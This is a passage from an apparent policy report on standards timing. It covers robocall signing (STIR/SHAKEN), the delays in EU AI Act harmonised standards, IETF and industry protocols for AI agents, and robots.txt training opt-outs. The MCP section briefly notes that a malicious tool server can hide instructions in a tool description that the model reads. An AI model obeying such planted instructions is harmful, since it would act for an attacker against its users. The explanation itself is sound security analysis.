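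The exemption for small carriers covered many of the companies that mattered most for stopping robocalls. The seven largest US carriers originated only 2% of unwanted robocalls in the first half of 2023, down from 8% a year earlier, according to TNS's *Mind the STIR/SHAKEN Gap* (2023). TNS, which sells call analytics to carriers, credited signing for the drop, but more than nine in ten unwanted robocalls already started elsewhere before it. The FCC declined to extend the small-carrier exemption beyond 30 June 2023, according to TransNexus' *FCC sends STIR/SHAKEN report to U.S. Congress*. When the FCC (2025) reviewed the remaining exemptions that December, two hardship extensions were still in place and the old circuits were still exempt.

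| Event | Date | Years after 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| STIR group starts | August 2013 | 10 |
| Core standard published | February 2018 | 15 |
| Large US carriers must sign | June 2021 | 18 |
| Small-carrier exemption ends | June 2023 | 20 |
| More than half of calls arrive signed | Mid-2026 | 23 |
| Robocalls clearly reduced | Not yet | – |

### Signed calls and signed robocalls

TransNexus, which sells anti-robocall software, measures the share of calls that arrive signed at hundreds of carriers using its software. The share was 54.8% in August 2026, the highest TransNexus had seen (TransNexus, *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026*, 2026). Less than a year earlier it was 38.0%, an 18-month low (TransNexus, *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025*, 2025).

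The largest carriers do much better, signing 86% of the traffic between them in 2024, according to TNS (2025). Among other carriers, the signed share fell by nearly a quarter that year, and TNS found robocallers exploiting those carriers' reliance on old circuits.

Many robocalls carry valid signatures. In August 2026 TransNexus classed 1.6% of calls signed at level A as robocalls, 3.8% at level B and 7.8% at level C. A level C call was about five times as likely to be a robocall as a level A call, but level A calls were four times as common. Level A calls therefore included nearly as many robocalls as level C calls, about five compared with six of every 1,000 calls that arrived.

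TransNexus ranked signing carriers by the share of their signed calls that were robocalls. The ten worst gave an A, the top level, to 89.4% of their calls in September 2025 and 71% in August 2026. Some of these carriers probably lie, but others may not need to, because a robocaller who rents a thousand numbers has the right to use them and can properly receive an A. Peterson and colleagues warned in 2014 that robocallers could keep switching identities if numbers were cheap and nobody checked who was buying them.

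Carriers also have little reason to check their customers. Numeracle, a company that verifies callers' identities, told the FCC that carriers earn money from the volume of traffic, regardless of its integrity. The FCC can't tell from a signature whether the carrier checked its customer before choosing the attestation level, whereas California could test from an ordinary browser whether a website obeyed Global Privacy Control.

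### Whether people get fewer bad calls

Americans received just over 4.25 billion robocalls in June 2026, or about 12 per person, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026). YouMail sells robocall protection, and its count includes lawful calls such as appointment reminders. *Robocalls* cites researchers who were optimistic about signed caller ID in 2020 and later published explanations of why it had not reduced the number of robocalls.

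The complaint data are more encouraging. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, runs a register of people who don't want sales calls and reports the number of complaints they make in its *DNC Data Book 2025*.

| Year to September | All complaints | Complaints about robocalls |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.0 million | 3.4 million |
| 2022 | 3.1 million | 1.8 million |
| 2023 | 2.1 million | 1.2 million |
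| 2024 | 2.1 million | 1.1 million |
| 2025 | 2.6 million | 1.6 million |

Signing probably caused some of the fall in complaints, which was steepest in the year after the June 2021 deadline, but the complaint figures can't show how much. The FTC (2024) pointed to its own campaign against illegal telemarketing. Complaints about warranties and protection plans fell by more than 84% in a single year, according to WRNJ Radio's *FTC releases annual Do Not Call Registry Data Book*, which looks more like the end of a few large operations than the effect of a rule that applied to every call. People may also have stopped bothering to complain. Robocall complaints then rose by 46% in the year to September 2025, after the small-carrier exemption had ended.

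### Signing as a way to trace calls

Defenders of signing reply that it was meant to make calls traceable, and that stopping unwanted calls is up to others. Before signing, an investigator had to ask each carrier in turn where a call came from, using the number dialled and the time to identify it. A signature that stays with the call to its destination identifies the carrier that signed it, usually the one where the call began. TNS (2026) calls this tracing a critical part of the system, though it also reports falling trust in level A.

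The FCC keeps a database of carriers, and other carriers may not accept calls directly from a company outside it. In November 2026 the agency cut off eight providers for ignoring requests to trace calls, and it had removed more than 1,400 companies since January 2025, according to *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (Keith, 2026). The database held 10,872 providers in April 2026, but far fewer companies may account for most problem calls. ZipDX, a company that analyses robocalls, found that 45 carriers accounted for 90% of the problem calls it examined, according to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026).

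The defenders are right that the engineers never promised to end robocalls. But Peterson and colleagues expected signing to do more than trace calls. They expected it to prevent impersonation and, "to a lesser extent", anonymity. Congress required signing in order to protect consumers. Tracing also achieves little unless somebody acts on the result. The National Consumer Law Center told the FCC about SK Teleco, a provider that tracebacks had repeatedly identified as a source of scam calls. The carriers that received its traffic knew this and kept passing the calls on.

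Nearly half of calls still arrive without a signature to trace, and some carriers may prefer that. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025) raises the suspicion that some signers deliberately send calls over old circuits to "launder their identity".

In May 2026 the FCC proposed banning call routing meant to strip signatures, requiring carriers to block unsigned internet calls, and repealing the two remaining hardship extensions, according to an FCC fact sheet. Carriers would also have to verify the ownership, finances and record of any company whose calls they accept. These checks would begin at least 12 months after the FCC publishes a final rule. That puts them in the second half of 2027 at the earliest, more than nine years after the IETF published its standard.

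## European standards for the AI Act

The European Union passed the AI Act before the standards it depends on existed, whereas US carriers had a published standard to follow before Congress required them to sign calls. The Act, in force since August 2024, sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid, and leaves the technical details to standards. By late October 2026, only one of those standards had legal effect. Most of the high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 but will now start in December 2027.

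### The international standard

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission set up a joint committee on AI in 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage its work on AI, including who is responsible, how to assess risks and how to correct mistakes. Auditors can certify companies against it, but it doesn't set accuracy or safety requirements for particular products.

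The European Commission ruled that ISO's AI management standard was unsuitable for supporting Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system. Adopting the standard had looked like a quick option because European committees often adopt international standards unchanged. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission cited "foundational differences" over what risk means and what the two management systems are for. ISO's management standards treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, while the Act treats it as the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, software that wrongly refuses one loan applicant in a thousand may pose little risk to the lender's business, but the refusal can have serious consequences for the applicant.

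ISO/IEC 42001 also has practical gaps. According to BSI (2026), the British standards body, it doesn't cover reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities, both of which Article 17 requires, and it lets a company choose which data controls to apply. The Commission therefore asked for a new European standard.

### How a standard gains legal effect

CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, write most European standards. They set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. A standard that supports the Act normally goes through four steps.

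1. The Commission sends a request listing the legal requirements that the standards should cover.
2. JTC 21 drafts a text and puts it out to public enquiry, when anyone can comment through a national standards body. The national bodies then hold a formal vote.
3. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act.
4. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

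After the fourth step, a company that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity". The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that authorities must accept that the company's system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. Companies may instead show in another way that they comply.

The Act requires, for example, that a high-risk system have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Without a standard, a company selling software that ranks job applicants has to decide what is appropriate and may have to defend its decision to a regulator. A standard would let the company run specified tests and keep the results instead. EU product law has worked this way since 1985. Companies therefore have a reason to follow standards, whereas advertisers had no such reason to follow Do Not Track.

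### The request and its deadlines

In May 2023, the Commission requested standards in ten areas: risk management, data quality, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management, and conformity assessment (how to check that a system meets the rules).

| Deadline | Set by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Commission, May 2023 | Missed |
| 31 August 2025 | Commission, June 2025 | Missed |
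| Last quarter of 2026 | CEN and CENELEC, October 2025 | One standard published by late October |

The first deadline allowed 23 months for all ten areas, while ISO's default limit for a single standard is 36 months. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, notes that the request came well before the Act was adopted. The committee could therefore start early, but it had to work from a text that the European Parliament and the member states were still changing.

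In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) made a new request that followed the final text of the Act and moved the deadline to 31 August, ten weeks away. That deadline was never realistic, as even the draft that finished first did not go to public enquiry until 30 October, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18286*.

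In mid-October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed what they called an exceptional package of measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two changes. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for information and final comments. A standard could also skip the formal vote if its public enquiry went well, with any comments held for the next version.

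### One standard in force

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to be finished. It covers the procedures and records a provider needs over an AI system's life. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) called it the first harmonised standard for the Act, but the standard gave no presumption of conformity until October. The small drafting group can't have sped it up much, because the draft went to enquiry two weeks after the boards met.

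All the other standards were still in development on 21 October 2026, when the European Parliament's research service updated its note *AI Act* (2025). CEN and CENELEC will very probably miss their target of finishing the set by the end of 2026.

The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Instead, it refers their makers to a voluntary code of practice. The code also covers the Act's copyright duties, but following it gives no presumption of conformity.

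### The Digital Omnibus

Under the original dates, companies would have had to comply with the high-risk rules in August 2026 with no cited standards. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which tied the start of the rules to the standards, according to the law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. Once the Commission confirmed that standards or an official substitute were available, the rules would apply six months later to stand-alone systems and 12 months later to AI in regulated products. Even without that confirmation, they would start by fixed final dates.

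Parliament and the member states dropped the link and kept the final dates, as Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, reported.

| Type of high-risk system | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The member states gave their final approval on 29 June 2026, according to the law firm Garrigues, and the amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The amendments also gave generative AI systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to meet the Act's duty to mark synthetic media.

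Dropping the link between the standards and the rules' start date was probably wise. Under the Commission's proposal, slow work in JTC 21 would have postponed the rules, and some of the companies that must obey them help write the standards. With fixed dates, a company that delays a standard only leaves itself with less guidance when the rules start.

Parliament's research note lists the missing standards as one reason for the delay, alongside problems such as setting up national authorities. Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards are missing or inadequate. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it did not plan to do so, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Writing specifications would have taken time and needed many of the same experts, so they might not have been ready by August either.

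The new dates may still be too early. EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of public enquiry to citation. At that pace, a draft would have to enter enquiry by about 18 December 2026 to be cited by 2 December 2027, when the first rules start, and companies would have no time to put it into practice. Drafts that skip the formal vote may move faster. The Commission's 2025 request also expires on 28 February 2027 unless the Commission extends it.

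### Why the standards are late

The AI Act standards aren't especially late compared with other standards. EN 18286 took three years and two months from the 2023 request to adoption, a little less than Huitema's median for the IETF in 2018. Much of the apparent delay comes from a timetable that assumed JTC 21 would work faster than standards bodies normally do. But nine of the ten areas are taking longer than EN 18286 did, and people involved offer several explanations.

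At a meeting in late 2025, Commission officials said a shortage of technical expertise had largely caused the delays, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). These officials also set the deadlines, so they had a reason to blame something else. But the Commission has acted as though it believes this explanation, since it gives CEN and CENELEC grants that can pay for outside experts. The boards of CEN and CENELEC responded to the delays by moving the writing from full working groups to a few people, without adding experts. That would help only if the number of people who had to agree was slowing the work, so the shortage of experts may not be the only problem.

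The breadth of the standards makes any shortage of experts worse, because work on ten areas started at about the same time and drew on the same pool. The standards must also cover every sector, agree with one another and fit existing standards for products such as machinery. The Commission's 2025 review found faults in scope and in how the drafts fitted together.

The formal voting rules explain much less of the delay. EN 18286 spent 29 months between the request and the public enquiry, and a little over eight months between the enquiry and adoption. IETF drafts also spend most of their time in the working group. Skipping the last vote therefore saves little time, and CMS reports that several committee members warned the exceptional measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Reaching agreement within the working groups may well have taken much of the 29 months,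 but outsiders can't check this because the minutes are confidential.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work. It found that 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members it counted represented companies or consultancies. The Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in reply, in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. Both figures could be right if some consultants described themselves as independent. The committee's membership list names the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

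The campaigners' complaint concerns whose views shape the standards, not how long the work takes. Companies may plausibly have slowed the work, since they can gain from a delay and Simcoe found that commercial participation slowed standards at the IETF. But nobody has produced evidence that companies held up the drafts. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286, and the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to that standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

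The hardest part is probably writing technical rules about fundamental rights. In its 2025 request, the Commission called the subject "technically complex and novel" and required the standards to help eliminate or minimise risks to those rights. When it reviews the standards, it also checks for clear wording and reproducible tests that show objectively whether a system complies. A toy standard can state the smallest part that a child may safely handle, but there is no agreed figure for how far the rejection rates of men and women may differ before a hiring system discriminates.

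The order in which committees are finishing the standards fits this explanation. EN 18286 covers company procedures, and its drafters had earlier models in ISO/IEC 42001 and in ISO 9001, the general standard on quality management. The standards on data quality, accuracy and human oversight have to specify what a system must do, and none of them is finished. But the logging standard isn't finished either, although logging raises fewer questions about rights, so the difficulty of the subject can't be the only cause. The evidence is strongest for a combination of two causes, a timetable that was too short and the decision to tackle several hard subjects at once.

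CEN and CENELEC answer their critics by saying that JTC 21 has drawn the widest range of participants ever in European AI standardisation, and that the exceptional measures keep the public enquiry open to everyone. In a reply annexed to the Commission's, they add that they have done more than is customary to inform the public, with a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Their internal rules still bar outsiders from seeing working documents. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked whether the Commission could require more openness (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She closed the case in November without finding maladministration, but asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency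 around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new law to replace the 2012 regulation on European standards (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). The aim is to speed up standards development and give smaller companies more of a say, according to *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026). The Digital Omnibus took eight months to become law under pressure from a deadline. At the same speed, the new regulation would become law in mid-2027, too late to do much for standards that companies need by December 2027.

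## Protocols for AI agents

Companies published working protocols for AI agents before any standards body had started work on them. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools. In April 2025 Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other. The IETF has since begun work on how agents find one another and prove who they are, but it has had more trouble deciding what to add to MCP and A2A.

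### Booking a trip

Suppose a traveller in Lyon asks an assistant to book a three-day trip to a conference in Vienna for no more than €900. The assistant is a language model inside a program that carries out the model's requests. The assistant's maker and other companies have to follow the same conventions at five points.

1. The assistant checks the traveller's calendar and searches an airline's flights. It needs a common way to learn what each tool does, call it and read the result.
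2. It wants to deal with a hotel chain that runs its own booking agent. It needs discovery, a way to learn that this agent exists, where to reach it and which protocol it uses.
3. The hotel's agent asks whether a room facing the courtyard will do, then takes an hour to confirm the price. The two agents need a protocol that copes with questions and delays.
4. The hotel wants to know whether the request comes from a known company's assistant or an impostor, so the assistant needs an identity it can prove.
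5. The assistant pays. The hotel and the bank need evidence that the traveller gave it permission to spend this much on this trip.

The next day the traveller writes "cancel the hotel, keep the flight", an example engineers used at an IETF meeting in July 2026. The assistant must find the right booking, reach the agent that holds it and leave the flight unchanged. Its permission to pay the hotel should also end. Pamela Dingle pointed out at the meeting that a session is easy to start but hard to revoke, especially if the agent is no longer available.

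In the IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026), an engineer who helped start the work sees little need to standardise how a person talks to an agent, because that depends on the particular agent. Standards matter more for messages to tools and other agents, which often pass between organisations. Without a common protocol, ten assistants and 200 services would need 2,000 separate connectors. With one, each assistant and each service would need a single implementation, or 210 in total.

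### How MCP and A2A work

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an assistant. An airline might run one with tools for searching flights and reserving seats.

1. The assistant's program asks the airline's server which tools it has.
2. The server returns a list with each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it needs, such as two cities and a date.
3. The program gives the list to the model along with the traveller's request. The model answers that it wants to search for flights from Lyon to Vienna on 9 March.
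4. The program sends that call to the server, perhaps after asking the traveller to approve it, and the server returns the flights.
5. The program passes the result to the model, which chooses the next step.

The model never contacts the airline directly, so the program can refuse a call. But the model reads whatever the server sends, and a malicious server can hide instructions in a tool's description. MCP specifies the format of the messages but can't guarantee that their content is trustworthy.

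A2A is for communicating with another agent that may ask questions or need time to reply. The hotel chain publishes an "agent card", a file on its website that lists what its agent does, where to reach it and how to log in. The assistant sends a message, and the hotel's agent answers at once or opens a task with its own ID. The task moves through states such as working, waiting for input, completed or cancelled, so the hotel's agent can ask about the courtyard and confirm an hour later. A separate context ID links tasks that serve the same purpose.

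The two protocols overlap, since a developer can present the hotel's agent to the assistant as just another MCP tool.

Both A2A and MCP now belong to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Google handed over A2A in June 2025. In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. MCP's existing maintainers kept control of technical decisions. The move made it easier for competitors to rely on MCP. No standards body has approved either protocol, so at most they are de facto standards.

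The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a strong claim to be a de facto standard. *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (2025) found no standard way for agents to communicate with tools and data sources in April 2025, but OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had all announced support for MCP by the end of that month. When Anthropic donated the protocol in December, it reported more than 10,000 active public servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of the main software kits. Those figures come from MCP's creator, and downloads overstate use because a company's automated systems may fetch the same kit many times a day. Adoption by Anthropic's direct competitors is better evidence. The evidence for Agent2Agent (A2A) is weaker. Google announced it with more than 50 partner companies, but a partner's endorsement doesn't show that its agents exchange A2A messages with other companies' agents.

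### The IETF's agentproto proposal

Rosenberg and Jennings (2025) posted a first framework for agent protocols as an Internet-Draft in May 2025. Informal side meetings followed, including one in Montreal that November with 125 people in the room and about as many online. In a January 2026 post to a W3C mailing list, Raggett summarised a proposed charter that included a complete protocol for agents to work together, probably starting from A2A. The IETF had similarly developed HTTP/2 from SPDY.

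On 18 March 2026 the IETF held a session called CATALIST to review the many agent proposals inside and outside the organisation. The Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* describes it as a coordinating effort that was not meant to form a working group. A request for a working group, under the name agentproto, followed in May, and on 11 June the IETF approved a Birds of a Feather (BoF) session.

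By then the plan had narrowed to a protocol for long-lived sessions and a framework showing how existing mechanisms fit together, as proposed in *Agent Communication Protocols* (Krishnan, 2026). A session here is a connection that keeps its history, so two agents can exchange speech, text and tool results for hours and resume after an interruption. Krishnan presented both as building blocks that projects such as MCP and A2A could adopt.

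Most of the proponents came from companies that build or run networks, including Cisco, Nokia, Huawei and China Mobile, along with Alibaba. None gave an affiliation with Anthropic or Google, whereas Google itself brought SPDY and QUIC to the IETF. The IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* listed 12 related drafts in July, and half proposed carrying agent traffic over Media over QUIC, a protocol for live media that the IETF was still developing. MCP and A2A already run over ordinary web connections.

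The BoF took place in Vienna on 23 July 2026. The IETF (2026) published draft minutes with the results of eight shows of hands.

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
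| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Three-quarters of those who expressed a view wanted a group with this charter, but three-quarters thought the charter's scope was wrong. People probably wanted a group and expected to fix the scope later. The IETF does not make decisions by show of hands, and the chairs took the results to a mailing list. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the presenters, warned against confusing "is it correct" with "is it complete", so some of the 124 may have wanted more in the charter, though most of the criticism in the room was that it contained too much.

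The last two rows are more worrying for the proposal. More than three times as many people offered to write or review documents as to build the protocols. OSI also had plenty of willing authors. The number of builders may be low because some of the engineers who would have to build a new agent protocol work on MCP and A2A and did not attend, but then the IETF would be writing for engineers who were absent.

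The main technical dispute was about sessions. The proponents were offering them to MCP, but Maxwell Gerber pointed out that MCP's next version would remove the sessions it already had. With sessions, a server keeps a record of each conversation, so every message must reach the machine that holds the record, or the machines must share it. Without them, any machine can answer any message, which makes a busy service easier to run. Jonathan Rosenberg replied that a protocol could provide sessions and still work at large scale, and took MCP's difficulties as evidence that a new protocol was needed.

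Santosh Pallagatti asked why the MCP and A2A communities would rebuild their protocols on an IETF layer when both already handled sessions and context at scale. Ted Hardie wanted the group to concentrate instead on context, meaning what an agent needs to know when it takes over part of a task, and on how that context moves between companies. In the Vienna trip, the hotel's agent might pass the booking to a separate payment agent, which needs to know that the traveller has since cancelled. A2A has a context ID for this, and Brian Trammell suggested that the IETF could define what such an identifier means and leave A2A to carry it.

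The meeting ended with an invitation to rewrite the charter. Dapeng Liu of Alibaba said that someone from MCP had already proposed a change to it, which suggests that MCP's developers would rather influence the IETF's work than ignore it. It is unclear whether the IETF has chartered agentproto since. Another group's charter, approved in October, lists agentproto among the working groups it will coordinate with, which suggests that the IETF's leaders expected agentproto to exist.

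### Finding an agent

The other group, Discovery of Agents With Names (DAWN), held its BoF two days before agentproto's. It was chartered by October, three months later, probably helped by its much narrower scope.

Roman Danyliw, a member of the IETF's steering group, blocked the charter draft on 31 August, according to the ballot record. He asked how discovery "between organizations" differed from discovery across the internet, and whether the working group could ignore security properties that it had promised only to "consider". The approved text, in the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), clarifies the scope with examples. A phone might find all the agents in a shop, an employee those on the company's network, and a customer all the agents of example.org. The text also requires the working group to protect the information against tampering.

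The charter names DNS, the system that turns names such as example.org into addresses, as a possible basis. It excludes open-ended search, ranking and any judgement of whether an agent is trustworthy. In the Vienna example, DAWN's protocol would help the assistant once it knew which hotel chain it wanted, but would not help it find a quiet hotel near the conference. Eric Rescorla objected during the BoF that the group would solve an easy problem and "have no plan to solve anything difficult" (IETF, 2026). That is a fair description of the charter, but DNS is also a simple lookup, and search engines were built separately on top of it. With search and ranking left out of the protocol, whoever runs the catalogues and rankings will decide which hotels an assistant finds.

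The draft milestones in the IETF's *WG Review* (2026) schedule DAWN's protocol for submission to the steering group in December 2027, which allows about 14 months. If DAWN takes as long as the average document in Huitema's sample, about 950 days from adoption to publication, its standard will come out in mid-2029.

### Identity and permission

Websites need to recognise agents that use pages made for people. The IETF formed the Web Bot Auth working group on 23 October 2025 for this purpose. Sites now rely on lists of approved IP addresses, shared keys and the name a bot gives itself. Address lists are hard to keep up to date, and a bot can lie about its name.

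The group proposes that the assistant's software sign each request, much as carriers sign phone calls. A hotel can then identify which company's software is contacting its website, but not whether the agent will behave well.

The IETF gave the group a narrow charter, which excludes the identity of the person the agent acts for, the reputation of particular bots, and interfaces meant only for software. In the Vienna example, Web Bot Auth would therefore cover an assistant that books through the hotel's ordinary web pages, but not one that talks to the hotel's agent. The charter set April 2026 as the target for sending the main specifications to the steering group. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) still described the authentication work as under way in October.

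Standards for giving agents permission are less settled. Many online services use OAuth, an IETF standard that lets an app act on a person's account without learning their password. The person logs in to the service and approves a request such as "read my calendar", and the app receives a token that allows only that. MCP uses OAuth for servers reached over the web. But an ordinary token grants a type of access, while the traveller wants to authorise a specific outcome: one trip to Vienna, under €900, with no hotel if plans change. The assistant may also hand part of the job to another agent, which should receive less authority than the assistant has.

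Engineers disagree about whether to extend OAuth this far. Kathleen Moriarty wrote at the agentproto session that people had found it did not fit agents, while Krishnan expected the OAuth working group to do the work. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two rival proposals that are both called AAuth. Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth, while Dick Hardt's uses a "mission" to tie many actions to one goal. Hardt's proposal is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, an industry group for login standards. Hardie warned against conflating a token showing that a request belongs to the Vienna trip with one that allows a payment.

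A third effort covers both identity and permission. In late August 2026, WIMSE, an IETF working group on how software services identify themselves to each other, was adopting a draft on agent identity and authorisation. By December it had a draft on an AI Identity Management System, which is probably the same work under a new name. The draft leaves the details of delegation to OAuth. The drafts mostly deal with the moment when the agent acts, but Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out in Vienna that an investigator may need to know months later, after the tokens have expired, who was responsible for an agent.

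### The W3C and NIST

The W3C's work on agents has mostly taken place in community groups. Its AI Agent Protocol Community Group published first drafts of a protocol and use cases in August 2025. Interest is rising, and the *public-agentprotocol@w3.org Mail Archives* show 132 messages in October 2026 and 74 in November, up from 11 in September. The Semantic Agent Communication Community Group wants to define shared meanings for things such as a delegation or an agent's intent, so that agents interpret messages the same way. WebMCP, which engineers from Google and Microsoft proposed, also began in a community group. It lets a web page offer its functions as tools to an agent in the browser, so the agent doesn't have to guess which button to press. It is the proposal most likely to spread quickly, because both companies make browsers.

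In February 2026 NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST also asked for comments on a paper about identity and authorisation for software agents. Its role here is looser than it was in post-quantum cryptography. An agent protocol can be awkward or badly matched to its users without being broken, so NIST would have much less to judge in a contest like the one for encryption.

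### How entrenched each layer is

The three tests of entrenchment (one dominant method, products that depend on it, and a refusal to change) give different results for different layers.

| Layer | Main method now | Formal work | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | MCP | None confirmed | Dominant but still changing |
| Agent to agent | A2A, private methods | None confirmed | Open |
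| Discovery | Agent cards, private catalogues | DAWN, October 2026 | Open |
| Identity to websites | Addresses, bot names, shared keys | Web Bot Auth, October 2025 | Old methods widespread |
| Permission | OAuth | WIMSE draft, late 2026 | OAuth settled, agent extensions open |

MCP comes closest to being entrenched. It probably passes the first test for connections between agents and outside tools, although developers can still let an agent call a service directly. It passes the second because OpenAI, for example, built the system for adding apps to ChatGPT on it. The third is untested because no standards body has asked MCP's users to change. Its developers are changing it themselves and published four versions between November 2024 and November 2025. Through 2025, clients and servers negotiated a version when they connected. Old versions could still stay in use, as SSL's did, because no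 single owner could switch off the thousands of small MCP servers.

A2A is unsettled for a different reason, since too few independent companies seem to depend on it for change to be expensive. Discovery is also unsettled, because a company can publish its agent's details in several formats at little cost.

Existing identity practices may be harder to change. Many sites block or admit bots by IP address, and they will keep doing so for bots that don't sign their requests. But a few suppliers filter traffic for a large share of the web, and they could accept signatures on their customers' behalf, as they did when they adopted post-quantum encryption. OAuth is the most firmly established of all, which helps proposals that extend it and seriously hinders any that would replace it.

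The IETF has responded to AI agents fairly quickly by its own standards. DAWN's response lag was 18 months, counting from A2A's first agent cards, which is half the lag for SPDY. Web Bot Auth started 11 months after MCP's release. Counting from the simple web crawlers of the 1990s, however, the IETF took about 30 years to begin authenticating bots.

### Standardise now, or wait

Supporters of early standards work fear that companies will build incompatible systems. Suhas Nandakumar told the Vienna meeting that there are dozens of agent frameworks, each with its own way of carrying messages, and that keys left within an agent's reach create security gaps. But this is mainly an argument for a common protocol, and MCP supplies one for tools without help from a standards body. The case for the IETF has to rest on something it does better than a consortium. One possibility is its rigour on privacy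 and security, which Cullen Jennings cited. He also said that some uses of agents may not be possible with reasonable security today.

Opponents think the designs are too young to standardise. Grace Rachmany suggested that the apparent fragmentation could be early experimentation, and asked how quickly the IETF could change course if it chose the wrong framework. Stephen Farrell was most concerned about authorisation, because nobody had shown that agents can safely pass along such complicated information. Farrell wanted others to build a proof of concept first, and then the IETF could fill the gaps. MCP's history supports this caution. If the IETF had adopted MCP in 2025 and begun refining its sessions, it would have been standardising a feature that the developers were about to drop.

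Waiting for a formal standard does the least harm for protocols that connect agents to tools or to each other. The companies that make these protocols lose out when the protocols work badly, can revise them within months and have reason to keep them compatible. An IETF version of MCP would take about three years at the usual pace and would need the cooperation of MCP's maintainers to gain any users.

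The balance is different for identity, because websites have to accept proof from companies they have never dealt with. If one large supplier kept the only register of approved agents, it could decide which assistants may use the web. Under its charter, the Web Bot Auth group is to avoid such "architectural bottlenecks". Signing a request is also a well-understood technique, so a standard carries little risk of freezing an immature design. DAWN's lookup is similarly modest, and a mistake in it would be easy to correct.

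Permission standards are the hardest to time. As with cookies, a bad design may harm people who had no say in it, here through payments they never meant to allow. Companies that want agents to buy things will not wait for the IETF, and whatever they build first will shape what users are used to approving. But Farrell's objection still stands, since no one has shown a safe way to pass limited authority through a chain of agents. The most useful early standard would probably cover only a spending limit, an expiry date and a way to cancel, leaving missions and chains of agents until there are working examples.

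## Opt-outs from AI training, from robots.txt to the shared signal of 2026

Since 1994, websites have used robots.txt, a text file that asks crawlers (programs that fetch pages automatically) to avoid certain pages. AI companies now run crawlers to collect text and images for training their models, and many sites want to refuse that while still appearing in search engines. The IETF has been working on a standard way for sites to do this since January 2025. On 30 October 2026, before that work was finished, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a simpler method that an Anthropic engineer had submitted to the IETF the same day.

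### A file from 1994

Martijn Koster, who built one of the first search engines, proposed robots.txt after crawlers had overloaded web servers. An invented newspaper might publish this version today:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
```

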